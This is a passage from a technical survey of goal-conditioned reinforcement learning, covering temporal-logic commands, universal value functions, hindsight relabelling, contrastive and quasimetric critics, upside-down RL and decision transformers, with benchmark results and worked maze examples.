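Jackermeier and Abate tested this on sixteen complex formulas in three environments, without training on those formulas. DeepLTL succeeded in 86% to 100% of episodes, depending on the formula, averaging 96%. LTL2Action averaged 61% and fell to 7% on one formula. GCRL-LTL, which searches the automaton but trains its policy on single subgoals, averaged 80%. DeepLTL can also handle tasks that never end, such as visiting blue and green in turn forever, which LTL2Action cannot.

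New formulas are therefore much easier for the policy when they break down into familiar parts. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) reports that the success rate of another automaton-based method fell from 94% to 70% in one environment as the formulas became more complex. Its own method gives the policy one subgoal at a time, along with what to avoid. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) instead keeps the sequence and describes each step with a short logical formula.

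DeepLTL compares candidate plans at run time. Each plan is a sequence of subgoals, and the program outside the network lists the plans. But the network produces the individual moves without any visible search.

### Skill codes

With skill codes, the designer trains the network first and finds out afterwards what each command does. The network receives an arbitrary code z, such as a number from 1 to 20, and training rewards it for behaving differently enough under each code that an observer could tell which one it received. Formally, training maximises the mutual information I(Z;S′) between the code Z and some record S′ of the behaviour. Someone then has to find or learn a map f from goals to codes, so that the command for goal g is z = f(g).

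It is not obvious why being easy to tell apart should make skills useful for reaching goals. Modirshanechi and colleagues connect the two through *goal sensitivity*, which is how much better an agent does at reaching g when commanded to reach g than when given a goal at random. If there are N possible goals, all equally likely, and the agent must be at its goal at exactly step K, they prove that

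average success = goal sensitivity + 1/N.

A maze agent that ignores its input has a sensitivity of 0 but still succeeds 5% of the time, because it must end in one of the twenty cells. A perfect agent has a sensitivity of 0.95. The same equation holds for an agent that earns rewards whenever it is at the goal, if average return replaces success.

They then show that goal sensitivity bounds the mutual information from above and below, provided that S′ matches the meaning of "reach". If the agent has to be at the goal at step K, S′ should be the state at step K. A mismatch can make the skills useless. For example, two eight-move routes lead from a1 to e5, one through c1 and e3 and the other through a3 and c5. An observer who sees the whole walk can always tell them apart, so they are ideal skills when S′ is the whole path. But both end at e5, so no map f can use them to reach any other cell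 at step eight. The proofs assume that there are finitely many states and that each goal specifies the whole state, which is rarely true of robots.

### Matching the command to the job

Methods that accept a wider range of commands tend to do worse on simple ones. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmarks, a method that learns distances to goals scored 30 on moving a single cube to a target, while the two forward-backward methods scored 2 and 3. If every command is a destination, target states are the better choice. They are also easy to train with, since hindsight relabelling turns every episode into examples and success can be checked by comparing two states. Success is harder to check with images, because two photographs of the same place seldom match exactly.

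A reward function suits tasks with trade-offs, but the return alone doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. Tirinzoni and colleagues had to train a separate agent on each of the 45 rewards to learn that their model, Meta Motivo, achieved about 61% of the possible return. But the separate agents' higher returns added little that people wanted. Human raters judged that both kinds of agent did what the reward was meant to produce about equally often, and found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83% of cases.

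Formulas are the best choice when order or prohibitions matter and reliable detectors exist, because a program can then evaluate every episode. A formula can't tell the agent to avoid wet floors unless there is a detector for them. Skill codes make sense when the designer doesn't yet know the goals, although checking becomes necessary again once someone writes the map. Sentences cover the widest range of goals, but Vaezipoor and colleagues point out that training on them requires people to build a large set of instructions with matching reward functions for every environment. Since software can now translate many sentences into temporal logic, an operator can write a sentence, check the resulting formula, and use the detectors to determine whether the agent obeyed.

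## Training with a value function that takes the goal as an input

When every command is a destination, a designer can train an agent by estimating how far each state is from each goal. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) proposed an early method of this kind, DG-learning, for goals that change while the agent is in use. Q-learning, the standard temporal-difference method for action values, also works on these problems but ignores their structure. In the maze, for example, a step from c1 to d1 can improve the estimates for every goal, because d1 is one step from c1 wherever the agent is going. Kaelbling also applied relaxation, a classical technique for shortest paths. If the estimates from a1 to c1 and from c1 to e1 add up to less than the current estimate from a1 to e1, the sum replaces that estimate. DG-learning outperformed Q-learning in a moderately large artificial environment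 where actions had uncertain results.

A table with one value estimate for every combination of state and goal soon becomes too large, and it has no useful estimate for a combination the agent has never tried. Schaul and colleagues' universal value function, V(s,g), addresses both problems by exploiting regularities in the table.

### Factoring the table of values

Schaul and colleagues began with a simplified problem in which the correct values are available for some states and goals. They put these values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. Four of the maze's entries, with γ = 0.9, are:

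| | Goal d1 | Goal e1 |
|---|---|---|
| From a1 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| From b1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

One number per row and one per column can reproduce all four entries. If a1 has the number 0.9 and b1 has 1, while goal d1 has 0.9 and goal e1 has 0.81, each entry is the product of its row's number and its column's number. This works because the shortest routes all go through the doorway at c1, so each value splits into a factor for the part before the doorway and a factor for the part after it. If the entry for a1 and e1 were missing, we could still calculate it from the other three as 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73.

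The whole table needs more than one number per row. Schaul and colleagues give each state a vector φ(s) of n numbers, called its *embedding*, and each goal a vector ψ(g), so that

V(s,g) ≈ φ(s)·ψ(g).

With n = 3, the twenty-cell maze needs 120 numbers instead of 400. In a larger four-room maze, Schaul and colleagues found that one of the three numbers seemed to separate corners from the inside of rooms, while the other two together identified the room. The values kept getting more accurate as n increased further, but the agent's behaviour soon stopped improving. An agent only needs the best action to have the highest value, and a rough approximation is often enough for that.

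The second stage trains two networks by regression, one to predict φ from a description of the state and the other to predict ψ from a description of the goal. The second network can compute an embedding even for a goal with no column in the table, because it needs only the goal's description. In a small grid world, this two-stage training was about ten times faster than training one network on the values directly.

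### Goals held out of training

Schaul and colleagues scored policies from 0 (random) to 1 (the best possible). Their first test with new goals used a room of 7 × 7 cells with deadly lava, shown to the networks as a grid of pixels. They used a random half of the cells as training goals and tested on the other half. The agent did well enough on the new goals to be useful, but most of them were close to a training goal.

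When the training goals were all in three rooms of the four-room maze, the agent scored only 0.24 on goals in the fourth (standard deviation 0.08), much closer to random behaviour than to the best. Training on some goals still made others quicker to learn. In a three-room lava world, a network already trained on other goals performed well on new ones after about 1,000 samples, compared with 100,000 for a network trained from scratch.

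An agent in the real world has no table of correct values. One solution is to train separate value functions for some of the goals, all from the same stream of experience, and build the table from their estimates. For the video game Ms Pacman, Schaul and colleagues trained 150 such functions from the screen image, one for eating each of 150 pellets, and represented each goal by the pellet's position on the screen. They built the universal function from 29 of these and compared its predictions for five other pellets with the values the separate functions had learned. The two sets of values looked similar when drawn as maps, but the comparison was only visual. The only evidence about play was a remark that preliminary tests gave decent behaviour.

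The other solution is to apply the temporal-difference rule to the universal function itself, with the goal as an extra input:

Q(s,a,g) ← Q(s,a,g) + η[r_g + γ max Q(s′,a′,g) − Q(s,a,g)]

The maximum is over the next action a′. Training this way easily becomes unstable, because every correction also changes the estimates for other states and goals. Schaul and colleagues made it more stable by computing values from the distance between the two embeddings. The agent then behaved well, though not perfectly, when trained on about a quarter of the possible state-goal pairs.

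### Hindsight experience replay as an algorithm

Andrychowicz and colleagues combine updates of this kind with hindsight relabelling. Their algorithm, hindsight experience replay, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a starting state and a goal, and run the current policy with some random noise.
2. Store every move in a memory, together with the goal and the reward it earned.
3. Pick additional goals from the states the agent reached, and store every move again under each of them with a recomputed reward.
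4. Draw random moves from the memory and update the value function and the policy.

In the earlier example, the agent was sent to e5 and ended at d2. It receives a reward of 0 for a move that reaches the goal and −1 for any other move.

| Move | Reward with goal e5 | Reward with goal d2 | Value learned for goal d2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 to b1 | −1 | −1 | −2.71 |
| b1 to c1 | −1 | −1 | −1.90 |
| c1 to d1 | −1 | −1 | −1.00 |
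| d1 to d2 | −1 | 0 | 0.00 |

The last column shows the values after enough updates with γ = 0.9, if these moves are the only experience. The values rise towards d2, whereas the rewards for e5 are all the same and so don't favour any direction. Because the agent made these moves while heading for e5, the learning rule has to be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one way of acting from data that another produced.

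Andrychowicz and colleagues got the best results by relabelling each move with four or eight additional goals, chosen from states that came later in the same episode. Using more than eight worsened the results because too few moves kept their original goals. As in the bit-flipping problem, relabelling was decisive for a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. Rewarding the arm for bringing the object closer to the target did not work, with or without relabelling. Training on many goals was also faster than training on one, even if the designer cared about only one.

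They then ran the lifting policy on a physical robot. It succeeded in two out of five trials, and in five out of five after they retrained it with about a centimetre of random error added to its observations.

### Telling later states from random ones

Relabelling can also be the whole learning method. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a *critic*, a network that scores actions, without rewards or temporal-difference updates. The critic receives a state, an action and a second state, and learns to classify whether the second state came later in the same episode or is a random state from the data. Its score is again a product of embeddings, f(s,a,g) = φ(s,a)·ψ(g). Among the examples of later states, those soon after the action appear more often than distant ones, in proportions set by the discount factor γ.

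The best possible critic has the score

f(s,a,g) = log [p(g|s,a) / p(g)],

where p(g|s,a) is the probability of drawing g as a later state and p(g) is its share of all states. Suppose d2 makes up 5% of the maze data. If it is the later state in 20% of draws after a step north from d1, the ratio is 4, and if it is the later state in 2% of draws after a step west, the ratio is 0.4. The step north is better for reaching d2. Since p(g) is the same for both actions, ranking actions by f is the same as ranking them by an action value.

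However, the probabilities describe the behaviour in the data, not the best behaviour. If the agent that collected the data wandered after reaching d1, the critic's scores include the wandering. A policy that picks the highest-scoring action makes one round of improvement on that behaviour. An agent that can collect new data can improve again, but an agent with a fixed dataset cannot. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that each round brings an approximate improvement, assuming a finite environment, a perfect critic and a filter on the training data. They left the filter out of their main experiments because it sometimes made results worse.

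Even so, the method did well on fixed data. On the two datasets from the largest maze for a simulated four-legged "ant" robot, it scored 49 and 54, compared with 40 and 48 for the best temporal-difference method and 32 and 37 for goal-conditioned imitation. The temporal-difference methods in this comparison did not relabel goals, which may explain part of the gap.

### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

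Going from a1 to e1 by way of c1 can't be shorter than the shortest route from a1 to e1. If each step costs 1, the *temporal distance* d(s,g) under the best policy therefore satisfies

d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g)

for any intermediate state w. It need not be symmetric, because rolling down a hill takes less time than driving up. A function with these properties is called a *quasimetric*. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, prove that every optimal value function for reaching goals is a quasimetric with its sign reversed, and that every quasimetric corresponds to some environment. A designer can thus choose a network that computes only quasimetrics without excluding the right answer.

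Their training objective pushes all states as far apart as possible on average, but does not allow d(s,s′) to exceed 1 for any recorded move from s to s′. They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can get. In the maze, the recorded moves from a1 to b1, b1 to c1, c1 to d1 and d1 to e1 limit d(a1,e1) to 4, and the objective raises it to exactly 4. The four moves can come from different episodes. Kaelbling's relaxation had to make such combinations one by one, while here the form of the network guarantees them. The method assumes that actions are deterministic, and it recovers the exact distances only if the data cover the environment.

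Wang and colleagues tested it on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to gain momentum to get up a hill. All methods learned from randomly chosen actions and then had to reach nine different states. The best possible score is 100.

| Method | Score on nine goals |
|---|---|
| Quasimetric learning | 86 |
| The same objective with a symmetric distance | 73 |
| Contrastive learning | 54 |
| Q-learning with relabelling | 22 |
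| Q-learning with relabelling and a quasimetric network | 86 |

Judging by the last row, the advantage in this small problem seems to come more from the form of the network than from the new objective. But in harder robot-arm tasks, a quasimetric network trained with ordinary temporal-difference learning was among the worst methods. Wang and colleagues explain that ordinary learning requires the network to fit the values of imperfect policies along the way. Those values can violate the triangle inequality, and a quasimetric network can't represent values that do.

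### Much deeper networks

Reinforcement learning has mostly used networks of two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. The agents learned from experience they collected in simulation, without demonstrations or hand-designed rewards. The scores below are the number of steps, out of 1,000, that an agent spent near its goal.

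| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, pushing an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Ant in a big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid without a maze | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |

Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With 4-layer networks, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, while with 16 layers it walked upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over the wall in the U-shaped maze. Using 1,024 layers in the critic and 512 in the policy improved results in that maze further, but training took 134 hours, compared with about three for 4 layers.

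In a maze where the ant has to start by walking away from its goal, the 4-layer critic seemed to rate positions by straight-line distance, ignoring the wall, while the 64-layer critic's values followed the corridors. The twenty-cell maze poses the same problem, because b2 and d2 are two cells apart on the map but it takes four moves to get from one to the other. Deeper networks also reached some goals farther away than any in their training pairs.

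Depth helped partly by improving exploration. A second deep network learned far more than a shallow one from data collected by a deep agent, but both learned little from data collected by a shallow agent. Temporal-difference methods gained nothing from more than four layers, with or without relabelling. Contrastive learning did not reliably benefit from depth on fixed datasets either, and performance dropped sharply in two of the three environments tested. Poor exploration by the learner can't fully explain this, because the second deep network also learned from data it did not collect.

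*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses contrastive learning as its baseline because it was the main goal-reaching method to improve consistently with more layers. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) trains the critic on sequences of 3 to 15 actions instead of single actions. Carrying out a whole sequence works better than choosing a new sequence after every step when the agent collects its own data, but worse when the data is fixed. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

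### Fixed data and a better description of the goal

Researchers now compare methods that learn from fixed data mainly on *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 85 datasets from eight types of environment. The tasks include walking through mazes, moving objects and solving puzzles, with either exact states or images as input. It also includes six reference methods.

One of them, GCIVL, deals with a weakness of Q-learning on fixed data. The maximum in the update rule includes actions that nobody recorded, and a network may overrate them. As *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) describes it, GCIVL learns only V(s,g), using *expectile regression*. This penalises underestimates more than overestimates, so V leans towards the best outcomes in the data. The policy then imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to higher values. *Dual Advantage Fields*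 (2026) notes that the estimates are too optimistic when results depend on chance. This is because a lucky outcome looks like the result of a good decision.

Average scores can hide large differences between goals. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports results for five pairs of start and goal in one large maze, where the agent is a moving point. GCIVL succeeded in 94%, 0%, 100%, 3% and 44% of attempts. Contrastive learning averaged only 33%, against 48% for GCIVL, but reached the second goal in 42% of attempts. An imitation method had the highest average, 71%. An operator who wants to redirect the agent can tell little from the average about whether a particular command will work.

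In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) give the policy its goal as a list of the goal's temporal distances from every state. In the maze, e1 becomes a list of twenty numbers, with 4 for a1, 3 for b1, 2 for c1 and so on. This is a column of Schaul and colleagues' table with distances in place of values. Park and colleagues prove that the list contains enough information for an optimal policy. They also prove that two images of the same situation get the same list, however much their backgrounds differ, as long as each image belongs to only one situation.

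Such a list is too long for most environments and requires the true distances. In practice, Park and colleagues train a value function of the form ψ(s)·φ(g), where φ(g) is now the goal's embedding, and give the policy φ(g) instead of g. The table shows success rates in per cent on exact-state tasks, with GCIVL as the learning method.

| OGBench task | Original goal | Dual representation |
|---|---|---|
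| Robot arm, two cubes | 35 | 60 |
| Robot arm, several household objects | 46 | 72 |
| Ant dribbling a ball | 47 | 31 |
| Ant in a giant maze | 0 | 0 |
| Average of 13 tasks | 34 | 41 |

The dual representation had a 0% success rate on two puzzles with image input, where using the original goal images had given 22% and 65%. Park and colleagues traced this failure to processing the goal image separately from the current one. When they made the original method process the two images separately, its success rate also fell to 0%.

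*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) identifies wrong generalisation by the value function as a basic obstacle in long tasks. Its method, LAVL, had the best result on 20 of 22 OGBench datasets. LAVL combines a more constrained value function with a planner that works at several levels, so the gain may not come entirely from better values.

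### What is left to do at run time

After training, choosing an action takes very little computation. If there are only a few actions, the agent takes the one with the highest Q(s,a,g). A robot arm has infinitely many possible movements, so designers train a second network, the *actor*, to output an action that the value function scores highly. Once training ends, the actor can be used without the value function, as it was on Andrychowicz and colleagues' physical robot.

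These agents therefore fail the fourth check, since none of them compares plans at run time. The actor doesn't explicitly compare even single moves. Eysenbach and colleagues present this as an advantage, since their critic requires "no additional planning" to choose actions. The quasimetric agent on MountainCar comes a little closer to search, because it predicts the state after each possible action and compares the distances from those states to the goal. But it looks only one move ahead and relies on stored estimates for everything beyond that. An actor that outputs several actions at once does produce a short plan, but it doesn't compare that plan with others.

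Changing the goal g makes the agent use different stored value estimates, which redirects it only to the extent that those estimates are accurate. This involves no search, but a separate program could add it by planning over the learned distances.

The check is less conclusive for very deep networks, because a pass through hundreds of layers leaves more room for an internal search. The 64-layer critic's values follow the corridors of the maze, but either an internal search or a well-memorised map would produce such values.

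## Training by imitating what past behaviour achieved

The agents in the previous section estimate how good each action is and then act on the estimate. A designer can instead train the network to imitate recorded episodes, with each episode's outcome as the command. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed this for rewards. An action-value function takes an action and predicts the return. The method is called "upside down" because its network takes the return as an input and outputs an action. *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm.

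### A behaviour function with four rows

Srivastava and colleagues call what the agent learns a *behaviour function*. Given a state s, a desired return R and a *horizon* H, the number of steps in which to earn it, the function gives the probability of each action a. If there are finitely many states and actions, one can estimate it by counting:

B(a|s,R,H) = Nₐ(s,R,H) / N(s,R,H)

N is the number of recorded segments that start in s, last H steps and earn exactly R. Nₐ is the number of those that begin with action a.

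Their example has four states. In s₀, action a₁ earns 2 and leads to s₁, while a₂ earns 1 and leads to s₂, where the episode ends. In s₁ the only action is a₃, which earns −1 and leads to s₃, where the episode also ends. An agent that starts in s₀ or s₁ can have only three different episodes, and these give the whole behaviour function:

| State | Desired return | Horizon | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
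| s₀ | 2 | 1 | a₁ |
| s₀ | 1 | 1 | a₂ |
| s₀ | 1 | 2 | a₁ |
| s₁ | −1 | 1 | a₃ |

The third row comes from the walk through s₁ to s₃, which earns 2 − 1 = 1. An operator who asks for a return of 1 from s₀ therefore gets a₂ if the return is due in one step and a₁ if it is due in two. If a₂ earned 2 instead of 1, both actions would fit a request for 2 in one step, and the function would give each a probability of one half.

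The table answers commands by lookup, like the 380-line maze table. It responds to its input, but it does not predict where a₁ leads or compare a₁ with a₂. It has no row for a request of 3, so the counting formula gives 0/0. Finding the matching segments in a large dataset takes a lot of computation, and Srivastava and colleagues describe this as a search, though it goes through records of what happened rather than plans for what to do next.

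### From segments to an agent

A neural network can replace the table and fill in its gaps. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of an agent that has hit a ball a few times and seen how fast it flew. The agent should be able to work out that a higher speed needs a harder hit, even if no record contains that speed.

A program makes each training example by cutting a segment out of an episode. The input is the segment's first state, its return and its length, and the correct output is its first action. In the maze, each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching e1 adds 1. The direct walk from a1 to e1 therefore trains the network to go east from a1 when the input specifies a return of 0.6 in four steps, and east from b1 for 0.7 in three. Shorter segments of the same walk give further examples, such as east from a1 for −0.2 in two steps. Schmidhuber calculates that one episode of 1,000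 steps contains about half a million examples. Srivastava and colleagues used only segments that run to the end of an episode, because their tasks depend on the total reward and the network then has fewer kinds of command to learn.

Their agent collects its own data in a loop:

1. Fill a memory with episodes of random actions.
2. Train the network on segments from the memory.
3. Take the episodes with the highest returns and make new commands from them. The horizon is their average length, and the desired return is a random number between their mean return and one standard deviation above it.
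4. Run episodes with these commands and add them to the memory, which keeps only a fixed number of the best. Go back to step 2.

If the best episodes have an average return of 150 with a standard deviation of 20, the new commands specify returns between 150 and 170. Most of these targets are a little higher than the agent usually achieves, so progress depends on the network generalising and on some luck in its choice of actions.

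The program updates the desired return and the horizon after every action in an episode, as described earlier. In the game LunarLander, penalties sometimes raised the desired return above what the agent could still earn, so during tests the program capped the desired return at an estimate of the highest possible return.

### Results, and networks that ignored the command

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, with 20 runs of each algorithm per task. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, it did about as well as DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with neural networks. Another standard method learned faster and scored higher. The method clearly beat both in TakeCover, where the agent sees a screen and dodges fireballs. It matched or beat three other methods at controlling a swimming robot. On a double pendulum it was much slower than those three,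 and some runs never solved the task.

The comparison changed when the agents received all their reward at the last step of the episode. Most of the standard methods became unstable, learned very slowly or failed. One still reached good results in LunarLander, but only with a few of the settings tried. The upside-down agents kept much of their performance and improved on the pendulum. One would expect this, because temporal-difference learning has to pass a late reward back one step at a time, whereas the upside-down agents learn from segments of an episode, and a segment that runs to the end already includes the reward.

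Srivastava and colleagues also asked one trained LunarLander agent for a range of returns. The correlation between the desired and obtained returns was about 0.98. The agent could still land badly when asked for a low return, even though the later stages of training had mostly used episodes with returns close to the maximum.

Getting a network to use the command at all took some work. The obvious design joins the state and the command into one list of numbers and feeds it to the network. This gave very inconsistent results from run to run. Early in training the recorded behaviour is not very varied, so a network can predict most actions from the state alone and learn to give the command almost no weight. The remedy was to multiply the two instead of joining them. In the *gated* version, the first layer computes

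x = f(V·state + q)
g = σ(U·command + p)
y = x × g

U, V, p and q are learned, f is an ordinary nonlinear function, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The rest of the network receives only y, so the command controls how much of each feature x of the state gets through. In a second version, the command produces the weights that the network applies to the state. Both versions made the command harder, but not impossible, to ignore, since another agent that differed only in its random seed responded much less to the requested return.

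### Goals and advantages as commands

Two other groups developed the same idea in 2019. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019), Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues used a state as the command. Their agent tries to reach a goal, relabels the episode with the states it did reach, imitates its own actions and tries again. This raises the same problem as the maze example, where an agent went north from a1 and came back before walking to d2. Ghosh and colleagues avoid it by requiring only that the agent be at the goal when time runs out, with no extra reward for arriving sooner. The walk with the detour is then a perfectly good example of how to be at d2 after six moves. They prove that in a deterministic environment, with data that cover every possibility, the policy that imitates best also reaches its goals best. The proof does not cover environments that aren't deterministic,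 and *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) argues that this kind of imitation fails when outcomes depend on chance. On five simulated tasks, Ghosh and colleagues' agent did as well as or better than two standard methods, one of which used hindsight relabelling, except that the other did slightly better at opening a door. The agent's routes were fairly direct, even though the objective did not reward shorter ones.

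Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, used either the return or the *advantage* as the command. An action's advantage is how much more return it brings than the policy's average from that state, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Computing it requires a value function, which makes the method less simple, but the advantage version did substantially better than the return version on all the tasks they compared. Both still fell short of the best reinforcement learning methods of the time. They too found that multiplying the command into the network worked better than joining it to the state. Srivastava and colleagues point out a possible flaw in the return version. The network is trained on the return-to-go, which shrinks as rewards arrive, but the requested return stays fixed during an episode, so late in the episode the network receives combinations of state and request that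 it never saw in training.

### The decision transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, treated the problem as one of continuing a sequence. They used a transformer, the type of network behind GPT language models, which predicts the next item from the items before it. Each step of an episode contributes a return-to-go, a state and an action:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

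The direct walk from a1 to a5 in the maze, where a5 pays 3, becomes 2.6, a1, north, 2.7, a2, north, 2.8, a3, north, 2.9, a4, north. The network receives the last K steps and learns to predict each action from everything up to and including the current state. For a choice between separate actions, training minimises the average of

−log π(aₜ | Rₜ₋ₖ₊₁, sₜ₋ₖ₊₁, aₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, Rₜ, sₜ)

with k = K. For continuous movements, it minimises the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded action. Training the network to predict states and returns as well did not help. To use the agent, an operator enters a target return and the starting state. After each action, a program adds the updated return-to-go and the new state to the sequence.

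Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a random graph of 20 nodes. The agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a particular node, so the return-to-go is minus the remaining path length. They trained the network on 1,000 random walks of ten steps each. The operator doesn't know how long the shortest path is, so for this task the network also learned to predict the return-to-go. At each node, a program multiplied the predicted probability of every path length k by (11 − k)¹⁰. This weight is about 110 times as large for a length of three as for a length of six, so the program favoured short paths unless their predicted probability was very low. The program then sampled a length from the reweighted distribution, and the network chose an action conditioned on that length. The resulting paths were nearly as short as possible, and about 16% of them did not occur in any training walk.

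The larger tests used recorded play from four Atari games and recorded movements of simulated robots from D4RL, a benchmark for offline learning. The main comparison was with conservative Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that deliberately keeps its value estimates low. Chen and colleagues also tested plain imitation, using either all the data or only the 10% with the highest returns. A score of 100 matches a professional player on Atari and an expert policy on the robot tasks.

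| Test | Decision transformer | Imitating the best 10% | Imitating everything | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 268 | 29 | 139 | 211 |
| Qbert | 15 | 7 | 17 | 104 |
| Pong | 106 | 3 | 85 | 112 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Average of eight robot datasets | 56 | 57 | 40 | 44 |

These scores made the method famous in 2021, but the second column explains much of the result on robots. Discarding nine tenths of the data and imitating the rest, with no command, worked just as well. The transformer seems to have learned to imitate the part of the data that matches the requested return. On Atari, where the agents had only 1% of the available recordings, discarding data made performance much worse, and the transformer gained from learning on the bad episodes too. With the transformer, the designer also doesn't have to choose how much data to discard, which takes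 trial runs in the environment.

In another test, an agent had to pick up a key, cross an empty room and then find a door, with a reward only at the end. After training on 10,000 random episodes, the transformer succeeded in 95% of attempts and conservative Q-learning in 13%. A policy trained to imitate only the successful episodes also succeeded in 95%.

### Whether the transformer is needed

*RvS* replaced the transformer with a network of two hidden layers whose only input is the current state joined to the command. The command is a return in one version and a goal in the other. The table shows average scores, with 100 again representing an expert.

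| Method | Walking robots | Ant mazes | Robot arm in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, return as command | 55 | 26 | 1 |
| Two layers, goal as command | not tested | 54 | 54 |
| Decision transformer | 57 | 20 | not tested |
| Imitating the best episodes | 56 | 41 | 37 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 63 | 51 | 48 |

On the walking robots, the small network is about as good as the transformer. In the mazes and the kitchen, the type of command matters far more than the type of network, because a goal specifies where the agent should go and a return of 1 for success does not. The comparison somewhat favours goals, since the designer has to know how the task defines success to enter one. The conservative Q-learning scores in the last two columns also come from other researchers' publications. When the experimenters ran it themselves, it scored only 11 and 19.

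This doesn't settle whether transformers help in general, because *RvS* did not test Atari games. In one of those games, Pong, Chen and colleagues found that their agent's score fell from 106 to 2.5 when it received only the current step. They suggest this may be because earlier steps help the network recognise which of many recorded players it is imitating.

It is also unclear why joining the state and command worked here when it had been unreliable for Srivastava and colleagues. The networks in *RvS* were much wider, with 1,024 units per layer, and learned from fixed datasets instead of a memory that changed during training. Either difference could matter. The experiments show that performance depends heavily on network size, and that a designer can't choose the size by measuring how well the network predicts held-out actions. In the kitchen, networks with almost the same prediction error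 differed in return by a factor of up to 1.4. The small network also did worse than conservative Q-learning on three datasets of random movements, averaging 4 compared with 10.

The same experiments tested whether an agent has to collect its own data. Ghosh and colleagues had found that their agent learned much more slowly when a fixed policy collected the data. The small network, trained only on random episodes, reached 62% of goals on their five tasks, compared with 58% for their agent. Their agent did better on four of the tasks, so the small network's lead comes entirely from the fifth, door opening, where it scored 96% and their agent scored 28%.

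According to *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026), policies that simply take future rewards or advantages as input usually do worse than dedicated reinforcement learning, and often choose actions with a lower advantage than requested. The paper's method keeps the advantage as a command but changes both the training and the way the policy generates actions, so that the command has more effect. This method outperformed earlier reinforcement learning methods on 26 long tasks with rare rewards.

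### Where the optimisation happens

These agents can end up better than most of the behaviour they imitate, although imitation by itself doesn't improve anything. Kumar and colleagues derive where the improvement comes from. Suppose a designer wants the highest average return from a policy that must stay close to the recorded behaviour. If p describes how often each episode τ and return Z occurred in the records, the best new distribution p* has two parts:

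p*(τ|Z) ∝ p(τ|Z)
p*(Z) ∝ p(Z)·exp(Z/β)

According to the first line, an agent asked for return Z should copy the actions taken in recorded episodes with that return. Training the network achieves this but adds no improvement. All the improvement comes from the second line, which requests high returns more often than they occurred in the records. The constant β sets how far the frequencies of requested returns can differ from the recorded ones. Suppose 90% of the recorded walks in the maze go to e1 and earn 0.6, while 10% go to a5 and earn 2.6. With β = 1, 45% of requests are for 2.6, compared with 10% of the recorded walks that earned it.

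*Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) describes the same division as one between a *worker*, which carries out commands, and a *manager*, which chooses them. In Srivastava and colleagues' agent, the manager is the short rule in step 3 of the loop. For a decision transformer, it is usually the person who enters the target return. *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (Arulkumaran, Ashley and colleagues, 2022) attributes the agent's rising returns to repeatedly collecting episodes and training on the most rewarding ones. It also notes that leaving the command empty reduces the method to ordinary imitation.

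Selecting good episodes makes an agent harder to redirect. A memory that keeps only the best ones soon contains no examples of low returns, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that the agent may then stop obeying requests for them. When a command is loose, the training data also influence which return the agent aims for. Ashley and colleagues trained agents to earn more than, less than or exactly a given amount. In a game with six levers that pay 1 to 6, three levers satisfy "more than 3", but the agent mostly chose 6. The researchers suspect this happened because the memory increasingly filled with high returns. When agents learned to balance a pole on a cart with a memory that kept every episode, those told to earn more than a given amount usually earned only slightly more.

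Most of the optimisation therefore happens before the agent receives a command. Someone or something collected the episodes, a rule selected among them, and training compressed them into the weights. This is amortised optimisation. The agents compare no plans at run time, so they fail the fourth check, as the four-row table does.

The shortest-path demonstration comes closest to an exception, because at run time a program compares possible path lengths at every node, with a preference for short ones. But it compares predicted lengths without working out the paths that would produce them. The predictions come from the recorded walks, so if someone removed an edge from the graph, the network would still predict path lengths for the original graph.

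## Checking whether the agent delivers the return it is asked for

The second of the five checks compares the return an operator requests with the return the agent earns. If the operator requests 80, the episode should earn about 80. This check is easy to run on a return-conditioned agent because both returns are numbers on the same scale.

### Sweeping the request

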